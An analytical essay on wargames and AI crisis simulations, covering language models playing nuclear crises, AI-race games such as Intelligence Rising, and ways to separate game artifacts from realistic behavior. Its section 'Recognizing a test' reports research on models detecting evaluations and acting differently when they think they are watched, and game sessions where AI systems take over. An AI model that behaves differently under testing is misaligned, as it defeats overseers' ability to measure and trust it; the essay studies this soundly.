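Rules can also make a model cautious. In November 2025, George Mason University's National Security Institute had ChatGPT 4.0 play Russia against fifteen officers from twelve NATO countries, most of them defense attachés. The game began when Russia anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard (Wolfe, 2026, *Playing the Adversary*). When Norway tried to board the platform, ChatGPT sent armed coast guard ships to block the approach, protested at the United Nations, stopped Arctic oil exports and released staged footage of the incident.

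The attachés recognized this mixture of pressure and deniability as Russian, and it divided them over how to respond. But the Russia experts who reviewed the game found the AI too logical and measured. It never made a direct nuclear threat or did anything out of proportion. Wolfe gives two likely reasons: the prompt subtracted points for the risk of escalation, and models trained on a broad range of texts tend toward reasonable, consensus-style answers.

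Play was restrained in the Arctic game, which penalized escalation, but reached nuclear war in the tournament, which rewarded it. The models and crises were different, and the Arctic game was played only once, so this comparison is weak evidence at best. Still, it suggests that "language models escalate" is too general a conclusion.

### What newer models have changed

That conclusion comes from studies that are now mainly of historical interest. Juan-Pablo Rivera and co-authors (2024) ran simulations in which models controlled eight invented nations. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, most models escalated, some started arms races, and a few runs ended in the use of nuclear weapons. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern. Max Lamparth and co-authors (2024) gave models and human national-security experts the same scenario of a crisis between the United States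 and China. The models' choices could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when details of the scenario changed.

Newer models play more coherently. In 72 to 75 percent of turns in the tournament, Claude and GPT-5.2 did roughly what they had announced. Claude usually kept its word early in a crisis, then went further than it had announced once the crisis turned nuclear. In ten of its 14 appearances, it went as far as threatening to destroy cities, but it never carried out the threat. This regular behavior is easier to study than the sudden jumps of 2024.

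Language models can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, with the options in random order. In the escalation scenarios, all five answers matched for only 43 percent of the questions, and for 24 percent the model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A single game with a language model can therefore mislead as badly as a single game with people, although it is much cheaper to repeat.

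The direct comparison with human experts used the older models. The tournament, the board game and the benchmark did not include people facing the same decisions.

### The category-error argument

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, an article on the website War on the Rocks that responds to the tournament, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that treating games between models as wargames is a category error, because wargames exist to study how people make judgments under pressure and how they explain those judgments afterwards. A game without people produces data about language models but little evidence of how a war between human-led states would unfold. Panda and Reddie would rather use models to draft scenarios, help human players anticipate an adversary, and analyze debrief notes.

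Payne agrees that the tournament is mainly about how models reason. But he hopes researchers can work out where models do and don't think like human strategists, and then have the models play thousands of games to explore real crises. The disagreement is over whether such a comparison could ever make models acceptable substitutes for people.

The objection is convincing for a game about how a president would act, but much less so for one about what a model would recommend to a president, because then the model is the right player. AI crisis games also have a role for the AI itself, and human players can only guess how it would act. A present-day model can play itself, though its portrayal of a superhuman model is also a guess.

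Panda and Reddie also offer an explanation for the escalation. Much of the writing on nuclear strategy is about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Far less has been written about how to accept a defeat. Models trained on these texts should therefore find it easier to reason toward a nuclear strike than away from one. This fits the tournament, where no model ever conceded anything, and the benchmark, where models chose nuclear threats in about 8 to 22 percent of answers. But the models in the benchmark probably learned from much the same texts and almost never recommended using nuclear weapons, so the texts alone can't explain why nuclear use was so common in the tournament.

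### Recognizing a test

Even a game meant to study the model itself can mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by the probability that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

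These scores measure how well models recognize a test when asked, but how often they mention being tested without being asked varies widely. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet discussed being evaluated in up to a third of some runs. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models rarely mentioned it in a different set of tests. But a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, for each of six models, a simple classifier could tell test prompts from real ones using the model's internal activity.

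Recognizing a test can also change what models do. Li and colleagues cite several experiments from 2025 and 2026 in which researchers strengthened or suppressed the internal signals associated with this recognition, and the models' behavior on safety-related tasks changed. In principle, a model might behave well because it thinks somebody is checking, or badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation has consequences. Human players who guess what the designer wants can also change their behavior in either direction.

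This could distort comparisons between models. Suppose a model recommends an attack in 10 percent of the cases it recognizes as tests and 30 percent of the cases it takes to be real. If it recognizes 80 percent of tests, researchers will measure a rate of 14 percent. If its successor has the same two rates but recognizes 95 percent of tests, they will measure 11 percent and may conclude that the new model is safer.

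None of these measurements comes from a crisis game, where recognition works differently. Touchent's prompt openly calls the exercise an academic simulation, so the model doesn't have to detect that it is in one. But it may still infer the game's purpose. It could treat a nuclear game as a strategy puzzle and play to win, or as a safety test and act with restraint. Two models that are equally good at recognizing tests could therefore behave in opposite ways under the same prompt.

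### When models and people agree

Suppose a model and a group of officials both race to build dangerous AI in the same game. They may both be choosing as real leaders would, or they may both be responding to a score that rewards only the winner. If agreement is 80 percent likely under the first explanation and 70 percent likely under the second, someone who thought the two equally plausible should raise their confidence in the first only from 50 percent to about 53 percent.

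The nuclear games suggest this is a real problem. People playing for points in SIGNAL used nuclear weapons far more often than the teams in Schneider and colleagues' game, which had no score. Models show a similar difference between the tournament and the benchmark. The four studies count nuclear use differently, and scoring isn't the only other difference between them. Even so, models could match people fairly well in both kinds of game, and that wouldn't show which kind is closer to a real crisis.

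Models have also learned from human writing, including accounts of wargames, so their agreement with human players is not fully independent evidence. That agreement can still be useful to a designer who wants to test a new scoring rule on models before inviting forty officials.

Disagreement between models and experts is also hard to interpret. Lamparth and co-authors' models could be more aggressive than the experts, which is a good reason not to use those models in place of experts in that game. But the experts may have held back partly to protect their reputations, and the models may have taken the briefing more literally. The models have no careers to protect, but they differ from people in so many other ways that the difference in aggression can't be used to measure how much concern for reputation restrains people.

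Comparing models with real events avoids some of this, since real leaders weren't playing for points. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) has eight models play out a crisis over Greenland and compares their moves with what states did in territorial disputes between 1945 and 2015. A close match would be better evidence than agreement with other players, but the models could still be drawing on memory, because they have probably read about many of those disputes.

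## Reckless racing in AI crisis games

Racing is the finding from AI crisis games that has reached the news. In March 2025, Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* presented six years of Intelligence Rising games as support for the fear that runaway competition will lead companies to release unsafe AI. Players did race, often recklessly. Some of their reasons would also apply to a real company, while others came from the rules or from knowing that it was a game. The mix of reasons differs between reckless behaviors.

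### What the facilitators saw

Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew on almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024. When all research was public, the technology firms almost always raced to advance their AI. They poached each other's researchers and chose projects that would help them attract more. Firms close to the most advanced AI either ignored safety until the end or tried to get governments to pay for it. They then rushed to assign researchers to the missing safety technologies while preparing to launch. Almost every game had a player who championed safety, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that no team delayed its launch over safety concerns, even though the facilitators offered that option.

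In "quite a few" games, the runner-up attacked the leader. The runner-up was usually a state working with a firm from its own country. For example, China and Tencent hacked Alphabet to halt its project. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, at least one of them usually broke the agreement in secret.

Often, several teams reached the most advanced AI in the final turn. Each then rolled separately to see whether its system was safe, and a single failure meant a bad ending for everyone. If each system had a 70 percent chance of being safe, two systems would both be safe 49 percent of the time, and three would all be safe 34 percent of the time.

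The evidence doesn't support anything more precise than "almost always" and "quite a few." Each of the three facilitators reread the forms from their own games and listed what they had noticed. A co-author who had not run any of the games then led a session in which they grouped their answers. The three had helped design the game and had been exchanging experiences for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be. They also had no form to reread for 26 of the 43 sessions, and people probably remember a game with a missile strike better than one in which two firms tested their products on schedule.

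Ignorance of AI's dangers can't explain much of the racing. In at least 25 games, most players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five games took place at effective altruism conferences, where concern about AI is common. But only four games were for groups from AI companies, so most players had probably never had to decide whether to hold back a product.

### Rules that encourage each behavior

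Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the relevant rules next to most of the behaviors they describe. For example, they connect late safety work to the victory conditions and the final safety roll, and attacks by runners-up to the victory conditions and the teams' power scores. They also call the game implicitly zero-sum, meaning that one team's gain is in practice another's loss, although this isn't written in the rules.

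For each of five behaviors, the following table lists the possible artifact of the game, the real incentive that the game's rule may imitate, and an observation that could tell the two apart.

| Behavior | Rule that rewards it | Artifact that could produce it | Real incentive that could produce it | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | Researchers advance AI every turn, and a safe launch wins | Players want to win and have little else to do with their researchers | Profit and fear of being overtaken | Whether teams still race when second place is worth something and researchers have other uses |
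| Late safety work | A single roll at the end tests the final system | Players prepare for the roll, not for the danger | Safety work costs time that rivals can use | Whether teams start earlier when a system can fail in any turn |
| Attacks by runners-up | A rival's safe launch means defeat | A losing team has nothing left to lose | Fear of permanent domination, or of a rival's unsafe AI | Whether teams still attack when play continues after a launch |
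| Secret defection | The facilitator privately offers each party the chance to cheat | The offer suggests cheating, and nobody can punish it later | A secret lead is valuable | Whether teams cheat unprompted and well before the end |
| Hasty final deals | Each team has few policy actions, and the session has a fixed end | Players are about to run out of time | Governments often act only when a danger is obvious | Whether teams reach sounder deals when the organizers add an unexpected turn |

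### Racing

The research rules alone could lead teams to race. Assigning researchers doesn't use up a policy action, and idle researchers achieve nothing. A team that wants to slow down must either leave its researchers idle or assign them to something else, such as safety work.

*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) reported the same behavior in earlier versions of the game. In almost all games, players spent all the research resources they could on more advanced AI, even when its value was unclear and earlier advances had caused trouble. The designers had made researchers scarce, partly to create tension between teams, and had sped up technical progress, partly to make the game more dramatic. The later games kept a deliberately fast pace, which gave cautious players less time to organize a slowdown.

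The earlier games are also evidence that scoring doesn't explain all of the reckless racing, because players raced before the designers had added formal victory conditions. Players could still feel that they had won or lost, though, since they discussed at the end how well their role had done by its own goals.

Real firms might also race without a finishing line. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyzes two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, with no finishing line. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, slower than the firms' top speed. Once the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of safety research, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits.

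Suppose profits grow by 30 percent a year when both firms race, and safety research moves at half their top speed. If both firms instead keep pace with safety research, their profits grow by 15 percent a year without any risk. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster, racing together is worth less than holding back together once that risk exceeds (1 − 0.5) × 30 percent, or 15 percent a year.

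Each firm would still like to get ahead of the other, so the outcome that is best for both may not last. Fudenberg and Koh find that the firms race when the risk is low and hold back when it is high. At intermediate risk, either outcome can sustain itself, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. The firms in this model care only about their own profits, and any concern for the public would make it easier for them to hold back.

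Even when the firms are holding back, a firm that has fallen behind races until it catches up, while the leader eventually waits. A Tencent team that races from second place might therefore stop once it catches up, but a six-turn game may end before anyone can see whether it would.

Intelligence Rising may also have too few competitors. It normally has two technology firms. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors in which splitting the industry's resources among more firms shifts those resources toward speed. If the model is right, a real company could face more pressure to move fast than a team in the game does.

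People sometimes race even when doing so leaves both sides worse off. Participants in Fernández Domingos and Han's paid experiment often chose Unsafe even when the maximum risk was 90 percent. Two players who chose it in every round of a nine-round race would average 6.8 points each, compared with 59 for two careful players. Recklessness was not a mistake when the maximum risk was 10 percent, because two reckless players would then average 61.2 points each, slightly more than two careful ones.

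Participants who chose Unsafe in the first round were more likely to choose it later, which suggests that some people were inclined to be reckless before the game began. The experiment shows how people behave when the rules reward finishing first, but it doesn't show whether companies face such rules. Language models may be poor substitutes for human participants. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) put frontier models in the same race and found that their policies were more extreme than people's.

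Executives' statements support the view that the pressure to race is real. In September 2026, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom" and called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. A few days before Amodei's warning, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic left the industry, accusing them of "gambling with our lives."

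These statements are better evidence than anything a player says in character, because the speakers know the pressure firsthand, but they could also be self-serving. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead. Calling for a slowdown also requires little sacrifice until somebody slows down. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) described a rare agreement among the major labs but noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

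The companies kept releasing models. On November 18, Google DeepMind released its fourth in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. This pace is consistent with a race, but it doesn't show whether the company skipped any precautions. It also doesn't show that executives who called for restraint were insincere, since Amodei had written that progress would still seem fast.

Governments and companies also took some steps toward restraint. In September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six of them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Auditors may make a launch safer, but a company that hires them can still develop AI as fast as before.

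The tendency to race is probably not an artifact of the game. It appeared without formal victory conditions, it makes sense for profit-seeking firms when the risk is low, and people who run such firms say they feel it. It is harder to believe that real companies would race as uniformly as the teams did. Companies can slow one project, speed up another or turn to a different business, while a team in the game has a stock of AI researchers and a series of AI technologies for them to develop.

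### Safety work left until late

A team in Intelligence Rising gains little by starting safety work early. A single roll at the end tests its most advanced AI, so safety research that finishes just before the roll helps as much as research that finished years earlier. Until then, the team can use its researchers to get ahead.

Whether a real company could catch up so late depends on how much it can speed up safety research. In an extension of its race model, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* uses the formula 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is the speed of safety learning and τ is the time available. If we take the result as the chance that an AI is safe and set λ at 0.25 a year, four years of work give a 63 percent chance and one year gives 22 percent. To reach 63 percent in one year, safety research would have to go four times as fast, which would take more than four times the investment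 because extra investment brings diminishing returns in this model. A game that lets teams make up for lost time by moving a few researchers in the last turn makes waiting look much safer than it is.

Long turns may help explain why no team delayed its launch. In July 2025, Altman postponed the release of an OpenAI model that anyone would be able to download, saying the company needed more time for safety tests. OpenAI released it in August. Players can't delay a launch by a few weeks in a game with two-year turns. A team that waits until the next turn gives its rivals two years to overtake it, and a team that waits in the final turn never launches. Players who would have accepted a month's delay therefore look as reckless as those who would have refused any delay.

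There are also good reasons to expect real companies to leave safety work late. They can't fully test a system before it exists, and customers notice new features more readily than careful testing. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its safeguards against severe harm from its models. The new version allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

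This policy resembles the behavior of Fernández Domingos and Han's participants, who became more likely to choose Unsafe after an opponent had chosen it. It shows that OpenAI wanted the option to lower its safeguards in response to rivals, not that it has done so. Still, by making its precautions depend on its rivals, the company has acknowledged the pressure that the game is meant to represent.

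Firms in the game also spent a fair amount of time persuading governments that AI safety mattered, while postponing their own safety work. Players might have done this to slow down competitors or get public money, or they might have sincerely wanted every firm to be careful but been unwilling to go first. It isn't possible to tell which from the facilitators' summary. Postponing safety work seems a realistic response to competition, but the firms' complete refusal to delay a launch was probably due in large part to the length of the turns and the approaching end of the session.

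### Attacks by runners-up

Attacks on a leader are not always reckless. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that a state may attack because the leading firm has neglected safety, and that China does this more often when two American firms are racing each other. A government that believes a rival is about to launch an uncontrollable AI could see a cyberattack as the cautious choice.

Even so, games probably produce too many attacks. A team about to lose has no future to protect and doesn't need to persuade lawyers or generals. Organizers may also have asked for unlikely behavior. Avin and colleagues told players in early games to be realistic but not too conservative, and suggested that one in ten actions be something they thought had a 10 percent chance of happening. If four teams each took two actions a turn for six turns, about five of the 48 actions would be unlikely ones. This is useful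 for exploring what could happen, but someone who later reads that China attacked Alphabet won't know whether the players considered the attack likely or chose it as one of their unlikely actions.

Players may also see too clearly that they are losing. In Roussel and colleagues' model, if both states pause, the chance that the frontrunner wins is

1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is the size of its lead and σ is the uncertainty about the technology. When the lead is as large as the uncertainty, the frontrunner wins 73 percent of the time. When the lead is four times as large, it wins 98 percent of the time. A runner-up with a 27 percent chance has good reason to keep competing peacefully, but one with a 2 percent chance may be desperate.

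When research is public in Intelligence Rising, every team can see who is ahead. A real government would usually be less certain that it had lost. But uncertainty can also make attacks more likely, if a government overestimates its rival's progress and strikes a project that was years from success.

Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to prevent Iraq from building a nuclear bomb. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities in the early 1960s, but the United States didn't attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. These cases show that governments can have a motive to attack a rival's project but don't always act on it. We can't infer from them how often a government would attack an AI company, partly because a nuclear bomb deters rivals from attacking without necessarily giving its owner control of the world.

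Attacks also occurred in one session of the AI Futures Project's exercise, where conventional missile strikes destroyed data centers and much of the world's computing power. Players in that exercise pursue their characters' goals, so the victory conditions of Intelligence Rising can't be the only cause of such attacks. Both games have imaginary casualties and a known ending, though, and these could contribute to the attacks.

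According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, military conflict never improved a game's outcome. It destroyed data centers, led to the loss of AI talent and safety research, and gave the survivors a reason to launch in a hurry. Most people play only once, so they couldn't have learned this from experience, but a real government couldn't either. The fear behind the attacks is plausible and deserves attention, but the number of attacks is poor evidence of how governments would act on it.

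### Broken agreements and last-minute deals

The optional rule for treaties encourages teams to cheat. After the teams sign an agreement, the facilitator privately asks each of them whether it will comply or try to defect. A team that intended to comply now has to consider cheating, and may suspect that the designers expect somebody to do it. The facilitator asks all the teams at once, so none can wait to see whether the others comply.

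The facilitators' summary of the results may make cheating look more common than it was. Suppose four parties sign an agreement and each has a 25 percent chance of breaking it. The probability that at least one will break it is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68 percent. So there can be "usually at least one defection" even if three-quarters of the parties keep their word. The number of teams that complied would be much more informative, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't give it. They note that the defector was usually a team with substantial research resources, as one would expect if teams cheated when they had a real chance of winning.

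Cheating is a serious danger outside games too. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, in 1972 and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons program. AI companies can also hide their progress, since they use new models internally before releasing them. In an extension of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a new capability stays hidden for a fixed time. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival responds, and makes it harder for the two to keep holding back.

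This makes the game's link between weak inspections and defection more credible than its defection rate. But the designers wrote that link into the rules, so seeing weak treaties fail in a game can't confirm it.

Hasty final deals look more like a product of the session. The greatest danger often arrives in the last turn, when several teams become able to launch at once, sometimes because a team publishes a breakthrough and sometimes because the facilitator introduces the same breakthrough as an independent discovery. By then the session is almost over, so teams that have ignored each other for hours have only a few minutes to write a treaty.

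Real leaders sometimes negotiate this way. At a two-day summit in Reykjavik in October 1986, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed eliminating all their nuclear weapons and left without an agreement. But their governments kept talking and signed a treaty banning intermediate-range missiles in December 1987. In Intelligence Rising, players can't resume a negotiation that fails in the last turn, because the game is over. The failure may correctly show that a good treaty takes more than a few minutes to negotiate, but it doesn't show that the same governments would have failed if they had kept talking.

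### Cooperation in other games

Players in other games have sometimes stopped a race. In one session of the AI Futures Project's exercise, the US government was much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the players expected the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development, and humanity easily stayed in control. In another session, China's government was the worried and competent one. It considered both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable, but it could not get a pause, and the AI systems easily took over.

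One explanation is that the United States had more bargaining power. It had more computing power and more influence over other countries. If negotiations failed, it could go on to win the race at some risk of losing control of AI, so China was glad to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. China had nothing comparable to offer an American government that didn't fear an AI takeover. Even Brazil, an economic partner, was too afraid of opposing the United States to support China's counterproposal. China also had little time, since the scenario began about nine months before superintelligence. One of the organizers thought China could have played more aggressively.

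These are only two sessions, and they differed in more than which government was cautious. The first scenario assumed that the United States would lead an agreement, so the pause was partly built into the scenario. The AI's goals also came from a random draw, and luck or a skilled negotiator could have mattered as much as computing power. In a version of the exercise for the animal movement, a pause agreement collapsed soon after the players made it.

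Still, players given a government that feared AI did not automatically race. In the March 2025 Axios article, Gruetzemacher said that race conditions are very sensitive to changes of power in the United States. Some differences between Intelligence Rising sessions may therefore come from who won the in-game elections, and racing might be much rarer in a game that began with two governments that feared AI.

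RAND's four runs of Robot Insurgency seem to show even more willingness to cooperate. Smith and colleagues report that participants thought a rogue AI would require rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading. But if China had launched the cyberattack, participants would have treated it as an act of war and wanted a forceful response to prevent China from acting elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.

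These participants had no rival team and no product to launch, so they had no opportunity to race. There was also no one to reject their plan to cooperate, demand concessions or secretly break an agreement. Their recommendations show that officials and analysts can see the case for working with a rival against a common danger, but not that the rival would agree or that the Americans would keep the agreement after a month of mutual suspicion.

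We can't conclude from these games that rival teams cause racing and that removing them produces cooperation, because RAND's games differed in other ways too. RAND's players faced a different emergency over a much shorter time span, had no score and, in two of the four runs, had experience as senior officials in similar roles. Any of these differences could explain why they talked about cooperation. A useful comparison would give the same officials the same rogue AI scenario twice, once with a script describing China's reactions and once with a live team playing China that had its own secrets and goals.

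Intelligence Rising offers some evidence that a common danger helps teams cooperate. Avin and colleagues found that teams reached agreements more easily when they started early or recognized a shared threat, such as an unsafe technology nearing completion or a major accident. Teams sometimes overlooked earlier spying and sabotage once they saw the need to cooperate.

Two real rivals have cooperated over a danger of this kind. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms. This is good evidence that competing companies can hold back dangerous knowledge and coordinate what they say about it. But both companies are American, publishing the methods would have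 brought them little profit and a great deal of blame, and their statement announced no pause in the research. It would be much harder for them to slow the development of their most valuable products, or to trust a Chinese competitor to do the same.

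## Detecting and reducing artifacts of play

Organizers can measure how much of the racing in their game comes from a particular feature of play. The most direct way is to run the same scenario many times and change that feature in half of the sessions. This is a form of what an article in War on the Rocks calls an experimental wargame, in which groups with similar backgrounds play parallel games that differ in only one factor. Organizers should assign players to the two versions at random so that the cautious people don't all end up in one.

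### Hiding the last turn

In this invented example, organizers tell half of the teams that a game about an AI race will last six turns. They don't tell the other teams the length, but stop their games after six turns too. Before the first session, the organizers define racing as launching an AI system before its safety tests are complete. 80 percent of the teams that know when the game will end race, compared with 55 percent of the others. Announcing the end therefore raises the share of teams that race by 25 percentage points in that game.

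Hiding the game's end removes only one artifact, so the percentage of real companies that would race could be lower or higher than 55. The players still have nothing real to lose, and they may be racing for points or to act out the hosts' warning. Other artifacts could make teams too careful. If players hold back because they own no shares in the company, the real figure might be above 55 percent, or even above 80.

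Testing several features separately and subtracting all the effects doesn't work either. Suppose the organizers also run both versions without a score.

| | Players know the end | Players don't know the end |
|---|---|---|
| Only first place wins | 80% race | 55% race |
| No score | 60% race | 50% race |

Hiding when the game ends lowers the rate of racing by 25 percentage points, and removing the score lowers it by 20, but doing both lowers it by only 30. The effects overlap because a player who isn't trying to win has less reason to launch at the last minute. An organizer who tested each change alone and subtracted both reductions would predict a rate of 35 percent, but the actual rate with both changes is 50 percent.

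Such tests need many sessions. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between rates of 80 and 55 percent, organizers need about 51 results from separate sessions for each version. With 20 for each, the margin of error on the difference is about 28 points, so an observed difference of 25 points would be compatible with no effect. Counting the four teams in a session separately adds less information than four independent teams would, because they react to one another. If the correlation between teams in the same session is 0.5, then 40 teams in ten sessions provide only as much information as 40 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 16 independent teams.

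Time limits can also make it hard to hide when a game will end. Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL*, explain that they considered a random ending for their nuclear game but chose five fixed rounds because the board-game version had to fit into scheduled events. They acknowledge that knowing which round was last probably influenced the players.

Organizers need to schedule extra time for a game with a random ending. Suppose a group plays three turns for certain, then rolls a die after the third turn and each later one, with a 60 percent chance of continuing. The average session lasts 3 + 0.6/0.4 = 4.5 turns, but about 5 percent of sessions (0.6⁶) would go beyond eight turns, so organizers have to book the room for eight turns to be reasonably safe. If they announce that the game will stop at eight, players who reach that turn will again know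 it is the last.

Players can exploit even the end of a single turn. Letchford and colleagues noticed that when the planning phase of the board game had a fixed time limit, a player could set up an overwhelming attack in the last seconds, when nobody had time to react. They removed the limit and let players decide when to move on.

### Other features to change

Each of the following changes could reveal a different artifact, but each also risks changing something else.

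| Change | Artifact it could reveal | What else it might change |
|---|---|---|
| No victory condition | Racing to win the game | Players may stop trying |
| Points for a rival's safe success | Treating second place as a disaster | Players may follow the new score just as mechanically |
| More time for each turn, with the same number of turns | Choices made for lack of time | Players may get tired or bored |
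| Justifying each launch to a critical panel | Choices that nobody has to answer for | The panel's questions may give players new information |
| Invented names for countries and companies | Acting out a country's or company's reputation | Players may lose accurate knowledge of the real ones |

Removing the score is the crudest of these tests. Letchford and colleagues didn't care who won SIGNAL, but they needed players to care because the goals were meant to give players reasons to act. Some players ignored the goals anyway. A few provoked others for fun or used nuclear weapons at random, and some tried to arrange a peaceful three-way tie, which the scoring made impossible. The players who sought a tie may have been behaving more like real governments than those who followed the score. If players race less when organizers remove the score, they may be acting more realistically or may have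 stopped caring about the game.

Changing the value of second place avoids much of this problem. Half of the groups could play only for first place, while players in the other half get 1 point for a safe win, 0.6 for a rival's safe win and −10 for a catastrophe. Both halves would have a reason to try hard. If one half raced much more than the other, that would show that the usual victory condition affects racing, but researchers would still have to find out which point values resemble a real company's motives.

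Lerner and Tetlock's review suggests that a panel works best when players learn about it before forming an opinion and don't know its members' views. A panel of three former government lawyers might be suitable, but players facing well-known critics of AI companies would mostly learn to sound worried. Organizers could also have the panel listen silently in some sessions and ask questions in others. If racing falls only when the panel asks questions, the players probably lacked information more than accountability.

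Invented names can affect play even when players recognize what they stand for. While testing early versions of SIGNAL, Letchford and colleagues found that even a superficial resemblance to real countries changed how people played. They therefore avoided familiar coastlines and didn't color any country red, since players might associate red with an enemy. They don't report the size or direction of the change. Suppose attacks in an AI game become rarer when Tencent is renamed Company B. This would show that the name affects decisions, but not which version is closer to reality. Players may have been acting out a hostile image of China, or they may have known something true about how Chinese companies work with their government.

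### Checks within a single game

Most organizers can't run a hundred sessions, but they can collect evidence of artifacts in the ones they do run. After each turn, players could privately answer on their phones whether they would recommend the move if they held the real job, and what they think the exercise is for. Answering privately lets a player who was outvoted by her teammates disagree without embarrassment. If a player answers that the exercise is meant to show how AI races go wrong, the organizers have a reason to be careful in interpreting that team's launch.

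Such answers can be misleading. A player who says what they would do in reality is making another hypothetical choice, and when FeldmanHall and colleagues asked people to predict the effect of real shocks, most got the direction wrong. A player who has just launched a dangerous AI also has a motive to say that it was only a game, or that any company would have done the same.

Players may not know why they acted, either. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favored the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Likewise, a player influenced by the approaching end of the session might sincerely give a strategic reason for betraying an ally.

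Players' answers about whether they would make the same moves in a real crisis are more useful for comparing moves than for estimating how often each would happen. If players say they would really sign 90 percent of their treaties but carry out only 30 percent of their attacks, both figures may be wrong, but an analyst should probably treat the treaties as better evidence of real behavior. Asking during the game can also change how players act in later turns, because they learn that the organizers are interested in realism. Organizers can check for this by asking after every turn in some sessions and only at the end in others.

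The best time to record players' reasons is while they are deciding, before they know the outcome. JAPCC (2026), the journal of a NATO-accredited center for air power, describes players' decisions and the reasoning behind them as a game's most important data. A note that reads "last turn, so nothing to lose" is much better evidence of a last-turn effect than a late launch alone. But someone has to write such notes. The *NATO Wargaming Handbook*, from NATO Allied Command Transformation, which develops the alliance's future methods, recommends at least one or two analysts for each team when a game is meant to produce findings.

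Software can record some things an observer would miss. The online version of SIGNAL logged every chat message, as well as every action a player prepared and then withdrew. In an AI game, a similar log would show that a team had prepared a launch and withdrawn it after a threat, which the final list of moves would leave out.

Organizers can also ask former officials to mark the moves that law or procedure would have blocked or delayed. Suppose a set of sessions includes ten cyberattacks on rival companies, and two officials, working separately, mark the same seven as illegal or as needing months of approval. Those seven are poor evidence of what a government would do as quickly as the players did. The officials should not know how each attack turned out, since hindsight could make a failed attack look more obviously illegal.

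Deleting the seven attacks from the record doesn't show what would have happened without them. The teams might have looked for a legal way to do the same thing, and their rivals spent the rest of the game reacting to attacks that should never have taken place. If officials block moves during the game, players can respond to the refusal, but the game becomes slower and depends heavily on the officials' judgment. Governments also sometimes change or stretch the law in an emergency.

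### Remedies and their side effects

In *Wargame Pathologies*, Weuve and colleagues recommend that designers ask beforehand how each element of a game could fail. This takes little effort and probably catches many mistakes. But they define a healthy game as one that meets its objectives, and a game meant to teach teamwork can do that even if nobody behaves realistically. Designers who want to know what governments would do have to make that an explicit objective before the check can help them.

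Most other advice comes from practitioners' experience. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) reports conclusions that seventeen people who had worked on wargames reached by discussion, not experiment. They wanted an independent board to review everything from the game's assumptions to its analysis. They also thought the sponsor should play the opposing side and never play the friendly side or decide the results. Intelligence Rising, whose designers also ran and analyzed it, falls well short of this standard.

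**Experienced officials.** Downes-Martin and colleagues want players who share the "tastes and beliefs" of the people they represent, and ideally the decision-makers themselves. Pauly's comparison of officials with students supports this advice, but only as a way to correct for the effect of who is chosen to play.

Officials also have more to lose by looking foolish. NATO Allied Command Transformation reports that some players refuse to make any decision because they fear that others will judge it. Its remedy is to make games "safe to fail," so that players can use their best judgment without suffering for it but still have to explain what they did. This should help players who are afraid to decide, but it could also make bold players bolder, because real commanders do suffer consequences. Organizers have to decide whether fear or boldness is the worse problem in their own game.

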